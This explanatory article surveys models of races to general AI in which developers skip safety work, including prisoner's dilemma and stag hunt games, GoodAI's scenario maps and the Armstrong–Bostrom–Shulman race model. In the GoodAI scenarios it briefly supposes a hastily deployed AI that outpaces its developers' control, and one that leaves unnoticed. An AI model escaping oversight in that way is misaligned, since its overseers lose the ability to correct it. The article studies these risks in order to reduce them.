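# Modelling races to general AI in which developers skip safety work to be first

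## The basic choice between speed and safety

In an AI development race, developers, whether companies or states, gain by building a powerful AI system before their rivals. They usually want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some developers aim for the superintelligence that might follow soon after AGI.

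Researchers who model these races mostly study whether a developer spends time and money on making its system safe or skips some of that work to finish sooner. For example, the developer might omit a round of tests or break a promise to its rivals to delay a release. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, say that developing a system responsibly involves collecting and curating data, testing, studying the likely social effects, and sometimes doing basic research into whether the system is reliable at all. A safer product may also perform worse, like a self-driving car with a cap on its speed. Companies in every industry face burdens of this kind, but a race makes them heavier because rivals can get ahead while a developer is testing.

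Nobody has yet finished a race to general AI, so researchers have no past races in which to count how often developers cut corners and see what happened next. They use scenarios instead. They state who the developers are, what each wants and what each can do, then work out what follows by drawing a map, solving a game on paper, running a simulation or having people play the roles. A workshop in 2017 posed the problem in roughly this form. A scenario lets a researcher change one thing, such as the danger of the technology, and hold the rest constant, but every result depends on the assumptions. Askell and colleagues say that their paper analyses the more pessimistic cases and makes no predictions.

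### The terms

*First-mover advantage* is the extra value of arriving first rather than second. Askell and colleagues trace it to patents and secrets, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent. They also acknowledge that it may not exist, because a company that comes second can free-ride on the leader's research, learn from the leader's customers and wait until the regulations are clear. Some business scholars find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that holds for AI, developers gain less from speed and have much less reason to skip safety work. Companies may also race without a finishing line, competing year after year to stay ahead, and a small gap between them still gives each a reason to hurry.

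*Safety level* means how much precaution a developer takes. In some models, it is the probability that the developer's system causes no disaster. *Disaster probability* is the chance in a model that the race ends in catastrophe. It follows from the modeller's inputs and is not a real-world forecast.

In a mathematical race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, *enmity* (*e*) is how much a developer loses if a rival succeeds safely. At *e* = 0, a developer does not mind who wins, so long as the winner's system is safe. At *e* = 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang describe something close to *e* = 1. They write that officials who reason as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather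 than fall behind.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. It is stable in that sense, but it can still be very bad for every developer.

### A game with two developers

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Two developers each choose to be careful or hasty. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *e*. Only a hasty winner's system can cause a disaster, which happens with probability *d* and leaves both developers with 0.

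If both developers are careful, each is equally likely to get 1 or 1 − *e*, so the expected payoff is 1 − *e*/2. If both are hasty, they get that average only if no disaster occurs, so the expected payoff falls to (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2). If only one is hasty, it is certain to win, and its expected payoff is 1 − *d*. The careful developer is certain to lose, and gets 1 − *e* if no disaster occurs.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | *e* = 1, *d* = 0.2 | *e* = 1, *d* = 0.6 |
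|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1 − *e*/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hasty | Careful | 1 − *d* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Careful | Hasty | (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) | 0 | 0 |
| Hasty | Hasty | (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

If the rival is hasty, haste yields (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*/2) and care yields (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*). Haste is therefore better whenever *e* is above 0, unless disaster is certain, in which case both yield 0. The factor 1 − *d* appears in both expressions because a careful developer would lose to the hasty rival, so its care would not make the winning system any safer.

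If its rival is careful, a developer that switches from care to haste raises its chance of winning from one half to certainty, which is worth *e*/2. The switch also adds a risk of disaster, which lowers its payoff by *d*. Haste is therefore the better choice only when *d* is less than *e*/2.

With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.2, a developer does better by being hasty whatever its rival does. It gets 0.8 rather than 0.5 if the rival is careful, and 0.4 rather than 0 if the rival is hasty. Both developers therefore end up hasty and get 0.4 each, although both would have got 0.5 by being careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after a thought experiment about two captured partners in crime. The thought experiment took shape at the research organisation RAND in the 1950s, according to RAND's newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

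When *d* rises to 0.6, haste is still the best reply to haste. But against a careful rival, haste now brings only 0.4, less than the 0.5 that care brings, so a developer who expects its rival to be careful will be careful too. Mutual care and mutual haste are therefore both equilibria. Game theorists call this kind of game a *stag hunt*. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but one who doubts that the other will turn up does better to hunt a rabbit alone.

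The more dangerous technology therefore makes the race a stag hunt, in which cooperation can hold without anyone to enforce it. But two hasty developers do worse there, getting 0.2 each, half of what they get in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why the remedies differ

In the prisoner's dilemma above, trust doesn't help, because a developer who is completely sure that its rival will be careful still does better by being hasty. Encouraging care therefore requires changing the payoffs. If a penalty takes more than 0.3 from a hasty developer's expected payoff, haste against a careful rival yields less than 0.5 instead of 0.8. Care, which yields 0.5, is then the better response to a careful rival, and the game becomes a stag hunt. A penalty above 0.4 makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. Lower enmity has a similar effect. With *d* still at 0.2, any *e* below 0.4 gives a stag hunt.

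Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not all race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability law and customers have changed the payoffs by making safety failures expensive for the companies that cause them. They expect these forces to be weaker for AI, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, many of the people it might harm are not customers, and the damage from a large enough accident would exceed what any company or insurer could pay.

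In the stag hunt, the payoffs may already be good enough, but a developer lacks assurance that its rival will be careful. Askell and colleagues let *p* be the probability that one developer assigns to the other's cooperating, and say that it should cooperate when the expected value of doing so exceeds that of defecting. With *e* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, it should cooperate when *p* is above two-thirds. Halving the enmity, *e*, to 0.5 lowers that threshold to about 22%. The game is a stag hunt in both cases, which suggests that a policymaker learns rather little from the label alone.

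The same comparison yields the five factors for which the 2019 paper is best known. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they are more confident that the others will (high trust), gain more from mutual cooperation (shared upside), lose less by being the only cooperator (low exposure), gain less by exploiting a cooperator (low advantage) and lose more from mutual defection (shared downside). "Cooperate" here means keeping up an acceptable investment in safety, and companies that do so can still compete in everything else. Askell and colleagues add that the stag hunt is the easier problem, because any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, while some that solve the stag hunt would not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

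They use the factors to identify conditions that make a race worse. One is a close contest between two leaders, because each then has more to gain from a small betrayal. Another is disagreement about the danger, which the two-developer game can illustrate. Suppose *e* is 1, and one developer believes that *d* is 0.2 while the other believes it is 0.6. The optimist does better with haste whatever the other does. The pessimist knows this, and its best reply to haste is haste, so both race even though the pessimist thinks disaster is more likely than not.

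Assurance has practical obstacles too. Companies could show each other that they are being careful by testing one another's systems, sharing incident reports, or agreeing to pause when a test crosses some threshold. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, finds that American antitrust law may deter these measures, since competitors who jointly restrict output or exchange sensitive information risk investigation. Even where the law allows it, self-regulation has a mixed record. Askell and colleagues compare the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and has the better reputation. They suggest that the difference may lie in the government regulator behind the nuclear body, which can impose real sanctions. Such sanctions support assurance by changing the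 companies' payoffs.

They acknowledge that the two-by-two table leaves out some complications. Companies can take varying degrees of care, and a company may neglect safety without deciding to, because it failed to foresee the consequences. A rival may also be unable to tell whether a company has kept its word, and so have no clear breach to respond to.

### Which game is the real race?

The usual argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is that if we don't build superintelligence, they will, and that would be worse. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two versions of this argument and argues against them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement around superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breaking out is easy and a lag of months could become permanent.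 The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A state can build a bomb and not fire it, but on the safety advocates' own account, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

The essay's answer is a small model in which each side either builds or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that wins with its system under control gains *W*, and the other side loses *W*. With probability *q* the winner loses control of its system, and both sides lose *D*. Building while the rival pauses is therefore worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. Ash's 50%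 is the special case in which *D* equals *W*. If *D* is nine times *W*, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times *W*, to 1%. The author thinks the 9-to-1 ratio is conservative and points out that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have publicly given probabilities of 10% or more.

The derivation soundly establishes only that a mutual pause would be stable once both sides were confident in it, and the author says that "the hard part is verification and assurance". How hard this is depends on where the two sides stand relative to the crossover. On the same payoffs, a side should pause only if its confidence that the other is pausing exceeds (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a side that puts *q* at 11% has to be about 90% sure that its rival is pausing. At 20% it has to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11%. Governments that think the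 risk is just large enough to make a treaty possible would therefore need almost perfect verification to sign one.

Fear of losing affects a promise to pause differently from a promise to build carefully. According to the essay, the crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of a rival's victory can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It can raise the confidence required: at *q* = 20%, if losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises from 44% to 71%. In the two-developer game above, this fear does move the boundary, because careful developers are still racing and one of them will lose. A strong enough fear of losing can therefore break a promise to build carefully in circumstances where it could not break a promise not to build at all.

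Readers who replied to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mostly questioned the payoffs. One pointed out that for somebody who cares about using the resources of the reachable universe, winning might be at least as good as doom is bad. If winning is twice as good as doom is bad, the crossover rises to 67%. The reader first dismissed this because real decision-makers don't reason that way, but then reconsidered, because for an ageing leader, getting superintelligence soon could mean living more or less indefinitely instead of dying. The author doubted that government officials think about life extension, but thought the heads of AI companies might.

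The reader also suggested that losing may not be so terrible, because a rival who wins probably shares many of one's values. The author agreed that this changes the payoffs. If the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing, then at very low risk the game becomes Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a race to a pause, so there is no dilemma. Another reply described a game in which everyone is doomed if anyone builds general AI. That is an extreme case of Harmony, where holding back is a good choice whatever the rival does, and in the essay's model it arises only when doom is certain.

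But the limitation that seems to matter most, which the author concedes, is that the model assumes only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's system can cause one as well, Harmony covers the whole upper part of the range of risk. The two-developer game changes in a similar way. Suppose that a hasty loser's system adds its own, independent chance *d* of disaster. With *e* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.4, care then has a payoff of 0.3 against a hasty rival and haste only 0.27, so care is best whatever the rival does. At *e* = 1 the change makes no difference, because a developer that considers losing as bad as disaster gains nothing from avoiding disaster if it loses.

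Scholars divide along similar lines. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. The usual reasons for racing are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions imply that a race would be extremely dangerous to the racers. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, claims more cautiously that a moratorium is in a state's own interest under some conditions; whether those conditions hold now is a separate question. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the opposite framing in its title. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, works through a series of games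 and ends by adding cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation. Adding these risks moves the game in the same direction as a higher *d* does above. Much of the disagreement seems to be about how large the shared risk is.

Askell and colleagues think that one-shot games make cooperation look harder than it is, because a real race unfolds over many decisions. If developers can expect retaliation for a betrayal, even a prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. A LessWrong post, *Why I Think Pause Is Impossible*, counters that this race has an absorbing state, because whoever reaches superintelligence first may end the game for good, leaving no later round in which to punish a cheat. Askell and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, saying that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a one-shot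 game. The objection is strong against any agreement that depends on future punishment, but weaker if a single round is already a stag hunt, since mutual care is then an equilibrium even without later rounds.

All these games also assume that the players see the payoffs correctly. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring the incentives from the behaviour. Cities might race to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, but whether that serves them depends on what is inside the horses. The behaviour is also in some doubt, since Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that China may feel compelled to start racing if the story of a race becomes widely believed. In a stag hunt, that would be a rational response even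 if the story was false when Americans began to tell it.

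## Race maps that show actors, decisions and outcomes

The two developers in the game above each decide once, and nobody else is involved. In a real race, developers would make many decisions over several years, and governments, investors and the public would respond to them. Some researchers therefore begin by mapping the situations a race might pass through, the people and organisations that matter in each, and the choices that lead from one situation to the next.

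GoodAI, a Prague company, drew maps of this kind with the AI Roadmap Institute, a partner it had launched in December 2016 to collect and compare plans for reaching general AI. The video-game developer Marek Rosa had founded GoodAI to build general AI, so the company was mapping a race in which it might compete.

*Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2017) describes a meeting of six people at GoodAI's office on 29 May 2017. They wanted to know how to keep general AI research from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy sooner. They began with the strong assumption that the first general AI would improve exponentially, so others would struggle to catch up and first-mover advantage would decide the race. As the previous section described, Askell and colleagues doubt that coming first is always worth so much.

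### Two ways to draw a race

The simpler kind of map is a timeline that runs from top to bottom, with an arrow for time connecting one state of affairs to the next. The makers place symbols for the key actors, their actions and the risk factors around the arrow, each beside the state it influences most. The workshop's example covers the period before anyone has general AI. A timeline has no branches, so it serves mainly as a list of who could act at each stage and what could go wrong.

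The other kind of map is a graph. Each node is a state, and each link is a decision by one of the main actors, such as a company, a government or a rogue group. Several links can leave the same node, so the map can show what would have happened if an actor had chosen differently. Two routes can also lead to the same outcome. GoodAI colours good outcomes green, bad ones red and those in between orange.

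GoodAI had drawn a graph of this kind before the workshop. It concerns an imaginary company, C1, when it becomes the first to develop general AI. In September 2018 GoodAI published a roadmap from C1's viewpoint with a commentary, *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), which follows C1 through three scenarios.

### C1's three scenarios

In the first scenario, C1 has built general AI before its rivals. It can deploy the system now or finish testing it first. The prize for being first is enormous and the rivals may be close, so C1 becomes anxious, deploys too early and loses control.

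If the system improves itself faster than its developers can follow, humans no longer control the future. The system's objectives then determine whether the result is doomsday or a kind of coexistence, in which some people merge with the AI and others get nothing from it. If the system improves more slowly, there may be time to recover. The AI disrupts the economy, the groups it hurts demand action, and C1 joins a safety consortium because an accident has left it little choice. The consortium brings the technology back under control and might then rebuild the system safely and in the open.

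In the second scenario, developers see general AI more as a source of economic and social power than as a threat to human survival. They keep most of their research private and join alliances largely for the publicity, yet they do a lot of safety work. They must decide whether to do that work jointly or in secret. Various actors are calling for collaboration, but distrust and the value of a lead discourage it.

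If the companies collaborate, a few of them start with safety problems that have little money at stake. As trust grows, this could develop into an international body whose members work together on both algorithms and safety. GoodAI calls this body "United AI", after the United Nations. It thinks this route is more likely to produce a powerful and safe system, because all the available talent could contribute to safety features and testing.

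If developers work in secret, general AI may emerge in several places at about the same time, because of a leak, a close finish or a creator who gives the system away. The owners might then fight for absolute control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. C1 might instead keep its monopoly through tight security and a loyal team, in which case the outcome depends on what it wants. It might conquer the world, share the benefits or keep them for itself. It might also have no interest in this world and leave unnoticed to explore the universe.

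The third scenario is a gradual transition from narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Power shifts more slowly, which gives companies less reason to rush and more time to build institutions. They must decide whether to join a safety consortium for narrow AI, where they could learn to trust one another before the stakes rise. A company that works only on general AI might not join. Governments must decide how to support people whose jobs disappear, perhaps with a universal basic income. When general AI arrives, the outcome again depends on its creator's motives.

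Only the first of these scenarios depends on a decision to skip safety work. In the second, developers keep up their precautions whether or not they cooperate, and secrecy leads to war or inequality instead of an accident. Rivals who can't see one another's work are the ones who might start carefully and then cut corners when they hear that somebody else is close, so it is surprising that GoodAI's commentary doesn't include this possibility.

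### What the makers argued about

A map depends heavily on whether its milestones are near or distant, so Afanasjeva and colleagues suggest working with probabilities. They ask, for example, what map would suit a 25% chance of general AI within 15 years and a 75% chance that it takes between 15 and 400 years. Developers will also disagree about when general AI will arrive. If early predictions prove to be false alarms, developers, safety researchers and investors may trust one another less. People who have stopped expecting general AI soon may then underestimate the danger of a rogue actor deploying an unsafe system.

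The 2018 map focuses on C1's dilemmas, while governments mostly react. A map from a government's viewpoint might instead begin with whether to fund, inspect or take over a developer. Workshop participants listed many possible actors and actions, and found that drawing the same race from several viewpoints could reveal new scenarios and risks.

The participants also separated the time before the first general AI from the time after it. They concentrated on the earlier period because they wanted to prevent a race rather than deal with its consequences. But the C1 graph concentrates on the time around the creation of general AI, when much of the pressure has already built up. By then C1 has rivals close behind it, and the graph shows little about how that happened or who could have prevented it.

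The workshop favoured starting cooperation with small steps, such as companies training talent together or letting safety researchers work with industry, before moving on to harder matters. Problems such as making AI systems interpretable and avoiding bias need attention now and will still matter for general AI, so developers could work on them together even if they disagree about when it will arrive. The workshop also proposed a free, anonymous service, similar to a helpline, that developers could consult about safety without revealing their projects or losing their competitive edge. Afanasjeva and colleagues cite the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to caution that some forms of cooperation that seem sensible might make development less safe.

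*Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020), a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting, also recommends starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to create precedents and infrastructure for later. Olga Afanasjeva of GoodAI helped write both documents, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right.

### Tokyo and the public challenge

A second workshop met in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, with 14 participants from AI companies, universities, research centres and the press. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership report that participants identified another danger besides neglected safety, which was that a select few might keep the benefits of the technology. They also say that good intentions may not prevent a race, because developers might want to help humanity as soon as possible.

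Participants questioned whether all races take the same form. In a winner-takes-all race, one actor ends up years ahead of everybody else. In a co-evolutionary race, several actors advance at a similar pace, as the Soviet Union and the United States did early in space exploration. The form depends partly on the technology. A single general AI that transforms society quickly would probably produce one winner. A "Swiss Army knife" system, assembled from many specialised parts, could leave different actors in control of different parts. Participants thought ordinary progress in narrow AI was unlikely to start a winner-takes-all race.

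This relaxed the assumption behind the Prague maps. The Tokyo report pairs its assumptions with counter-assumptions. It assumes that companies in 2017 were competing for talent and slightly better narrow AI, and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might begin in perhaps 15 years. The counter-assumptions are that such a race had already started and that limited resources would prevent any overwhelming victory. Another pair concerns who can compete. If general AI requires a large, expensive project, the racers should be few and fairly easy to identify. If it requires only a few insights, a small group could win without anyone having known to invite it to a consortium.

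The participants also doubted that anyone should try to avoid the race. Competition can help people focus and bring out the best solutions, so they preferred to speak of managing the race. They wanted a future in which "it needs to be okay to come second", which in the previous section's terms means reducing enmity, *e*.

GoodAI then put the problem to the public in a round of its General AI Challenge called "Solving the AI Race", originally planned as "AI Race Avoidance". The round ran from January to May 2018. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, 194 people or teams from 41 countries registered and sent in 59 entries. Judges scored the shortlist from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance by the actors involved, ethical integrity and novelty. Six entries shared $15,000. They included a classification of global solutions to AI safety, a theory of international coordination, a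 plan for self-regulation and a proposed guild of AI engineers.

*Solving the AI Race finalists* (Rosa, 2018) reports the judges' conclusion that no entry was a complete and robust solution. The first round had aimed for variety, and the judges' scores for feasibility and acceptance were opinions about how developers would react. Rosa expected the next round to use more concrete measures of success and to test whether solutions were robust. Putting numbers on even one branching point in the map makes it easier to see what a solution has to change.

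### One fork in numbers

These invented figures illustrate C1's decision in the first scenario. If C1 deploys now, it is certain to be first, and its system works safely with probability 0.70. If it tests before deploying, the probability that its system works safely rises to 0.95, but a rival has a 0.4 chance of overtaking it and deploying an untested system, which also works safely with probability 0.70. As before, C1 gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 in a disaster.

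Deploying now is worth 0.70. If C1 tests, it has a 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 chance of winning safely, and the rival has a 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 chance. Testing is therefore worth 0.57 + 0.28(1 − *e*), which is better than deploying now only when *e* is below about 0.54.

The probability of disaster is 30% if C1 deploys now and 15% if it tests, whatever the value of *e*. A C1 with high enmity deploys now, which doubles the chance of a disaster that would destroy its own payoff too. It understands this risk but accepts it because it also counts a rival's safe success as a large loss.

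Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | C1 tests if *e* is below | Disaster probability if C1 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.54 | 15% |
| Rival's chance of overtaking is 0.2 | any *e* | 10% |
| Rival's chance of overtaking is 0.6 | 0.24 | 20% |
| Testing raises C1's safe success only to 0.80 | 0.21 | 24% |
| Rival also tests, and succeeds safely with 0.95 | 0.66 | 5% |

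C1's decision depends heavily on the rival's chance of overtaking. If that chance is below about 26%, C1 tests even at *e* = 1. C1's anxiety therefore matters too. With *e* at 0.5, C1 tests if it thinks the chance is 40% but deploys if it thinks the chance is 45%, so an exaggerated rumour about the rival's progress could be enough to make it deploy.

If the rival promises to test, the probability of disaster falls to 5% if C1 tests too, but the threshold rises only from 0.54 to 0.66, because C1 can still lose. If the rival instead promises not to deploy until C1 has finished testing, and keeps its promise, C1 does better to test at any level of enmity. A consortium could therefore agree on common tests and still leave its members in a hurry. Controlling the order of release would slow them down more, as would sharing the gains so that whoever comes second loses less.

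### How much a map can establish

Maps make omissions easier to see. A reader of the C1 graph can ask where the army is, or what happens if the secretive company becomes frightened, without knowing game theory. The Tokyo participants asked who was missing from the discussion, and their suggestions included the military, the media and future generations. But drawing an actor as one symbol can hide differences within it. Duettmann and colleagues warn that American accounts often treat China as a single closed entity, although many agencies with different agendas shape its AI policy. C1 is also a single symbol, but its managers, engineers and investors might disagree about when to deploy.

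Readers of a race map may not notice that a branch is missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this problem with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Each diagram had four to eight branches, including one labelled "all other problems". People were "quite insensitive" to what was missing. When a cause was left out, they should have moved its share of the probability to "all other problems", but they moved too little of it. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made this mistake less but still did not correct for it fully. Car faults are very different from general AI, but drivers at least have experience of cars that won't start, and nobody has comparable experience of a finished AI race to help them notice a gap.

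The C1 map is especially open to this problem because GoodAI chose "a few vivid examples" and deliberately included extreme ones to provoke discussion. That was reasonable for its purpose, but the number of red outcomes on the map doesn't show how likely disaster is. The graph has no probabilities, so a remote route to doomsday looks the same as a probable one. Later writers have chosen scenarios in other ways. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, identified their parameters systematically before building five futures, while *AI 2027* is a detailed story about fictional companies.

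GoodAI concludes from its map that collaboration, through a safety consortium or something like United AI, is one of the keys to avoiding doomsday or a war between AIs. In the routes it describes, a consortium recovers control after an accident, pools the world's talent or gives companies practice in trusting one another. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests on routes that GoodAI drew itself, and none of them includes a consortium whose members cheat or an outsider that reaches general AI before the consortium does.

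Rosa (2017), of GoodAI, had already raised the missing case by asking how anyone could guarantee a safe future if unknown actors refused to cooperate. The numerical fork suggests how much this could matter. If a careful consortium takes C1's place and an outsider takes the rival's, 12 percentage points of the remaining 15% chance of disaster come from the outsider's untested system and 3 from the consortium's tested one.

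Whether outsiders would join a consortium depends on what they gain, which may change during the race. GoodAI's *Report from Future with AI Workshop, Berlin* (2018) suggests that access to larger markets may attract participants while AI is still narrow, but that actors close to general AI will be able to obtain a much wider range of resources. An offer that persuades a company to join early might therefore not keep it in the consortium. In its commentary on the map, GoodAI lists finding incentives that work at every stage of the race as one of the hardest unsolved problems.

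## A single race between teams of unequal ability

In the worked example of C1's fork, the rival's chance of overtaking was an assumption. A race model can instead derive that chance from each developer's ability and how many precautions it takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of this kind, built at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The model covers any number of developers, called teams. Its most surprising result is that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities.

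### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. As in the two-developer game, a team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster.

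The Greek letter µ (mu) stands for the importance of ability relative to risk-taking. A team that gives up all its precautions adds one point to its score. If µ is 0.5, teams differ in ability by at most half a point, so even the weakest team could beat a fully careful rival by taking no precautions. If µ is 10, two teams differ by 3.3 points on average, and recklessness seldom changes who wins. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* to study a promise to share AI profits. They interpret µ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it safe.

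Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman work out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge. The teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

### When nobody knows anyone's ability

Armstrong and colleagues thought the case in which teams do not know their own capability was close to the real situation in 2013. Organisations knew what money and talent they had, but not how hard AI was or which line of research would lead to it.

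All the teams then face the same decision, so suppose they all choose the same *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. (When µ is large, scores are spread widely and a small gain overtakes few rivals.) Winning instead of letting a rival win turns a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s* into *s*, so it is worth *es*. The benefit is therefore ε × *es*/µ.
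- In the cases where it would have won anyway, its system is now less likely to work. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium, the benefit equals the cost, so *es*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*). Because *s* cannot exceed 1, the teams choose complete safety (*s* = 1) if µ is at least *en*. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*) when µ is below *en*, and 0 otherwise.

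For example, with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5. If one team cut *s* by a further 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. The cut would also lower its payoff by 0.01 in the half of cases where it wins anyway, which would subtract the same 0.005. Adding teams lowers *s* because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose gives up little by making its own system less safe.

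### When each team knows only its own ability

With private information, a team can base its safety level on its own capability, *x*. If all the teams use the same rule, *s* = *kx* with *k* below 1, abler teams take more precautions but still have higher scores, so the ablest team always wins. A team with capability *x* wins only if all its rivals are less able, which has probability (*x*/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

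A team that lowers its safety by ε takes an expected loss of ε times its probability of winning. A weak team almost never wins, so it loses almost nothing by being reckless.

The benefit comes from overtaking slightly abler rivals. Scores rise by 1 − *k* for each extra point of capability, so a team that cuts safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) abler than itself. The chance that its ablest rival is in a narrow band just above *x* is the band's width times (*n* − 1)*x*ⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹. Overtaking that rival is worth *es*, as before. Setting the benefit equal to the cost and cancelling terms gives *es*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *k*), and replacing *s* with *kx* gives *k* = 1/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1).

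A team with capability *x* therefore chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/*T*, where *T* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1 and *n* is the number of teams. If its capability is *T* or more, it chooses complete safety. With two teams and *e* = 1, *T* is 2, so a team with capability below 2 chooses a safety level equal to half its capability.

The disaster probability is the average of 1 − *s* over all possible winners. If µ is 2, the more capable of two teams has an average capability of 1.33, so its average safety level is 0.67 and the disaster probability is 33%. With no information, both teams would have chosen complete safety. In general, the disaster probability is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*T*) when µ is below *T*, and *T*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

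### When everyone knows everyone's ability

With public information, the leader's safety depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call Δ (delta), its lead over the second most capable team. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake, and its payoff would be about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, so it prefers to do so as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*.

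The leader sets its safety level *s* to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, or chooses complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses *s* = 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity raises its safety level to 0.6. If its lead is zero, it takes no precautions and disaster is certain.

The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), so races with more teams are closer. With two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, the average lead is 0.67. The average safety level is only 0.58, because a lead of more than 1 makes the winner no safer than a lead of 1. The probability of disaster is therefore 42%. In general, this probability is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) when µ is greater than *e*.

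### How the danger changes

The formulas give these disaster probabilities:

| Teams | *e* | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

As one would expect, the danger falls as ability becomes more important, because skipping precautions then gains a team less. It also falls with lower enmity. The danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own ability nor their rivals', because knowledge gives some teams a motive to hurry. Private information shows weak teams that they are weak, while public information also shows closely matched teams how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm caused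 by spreading true information.

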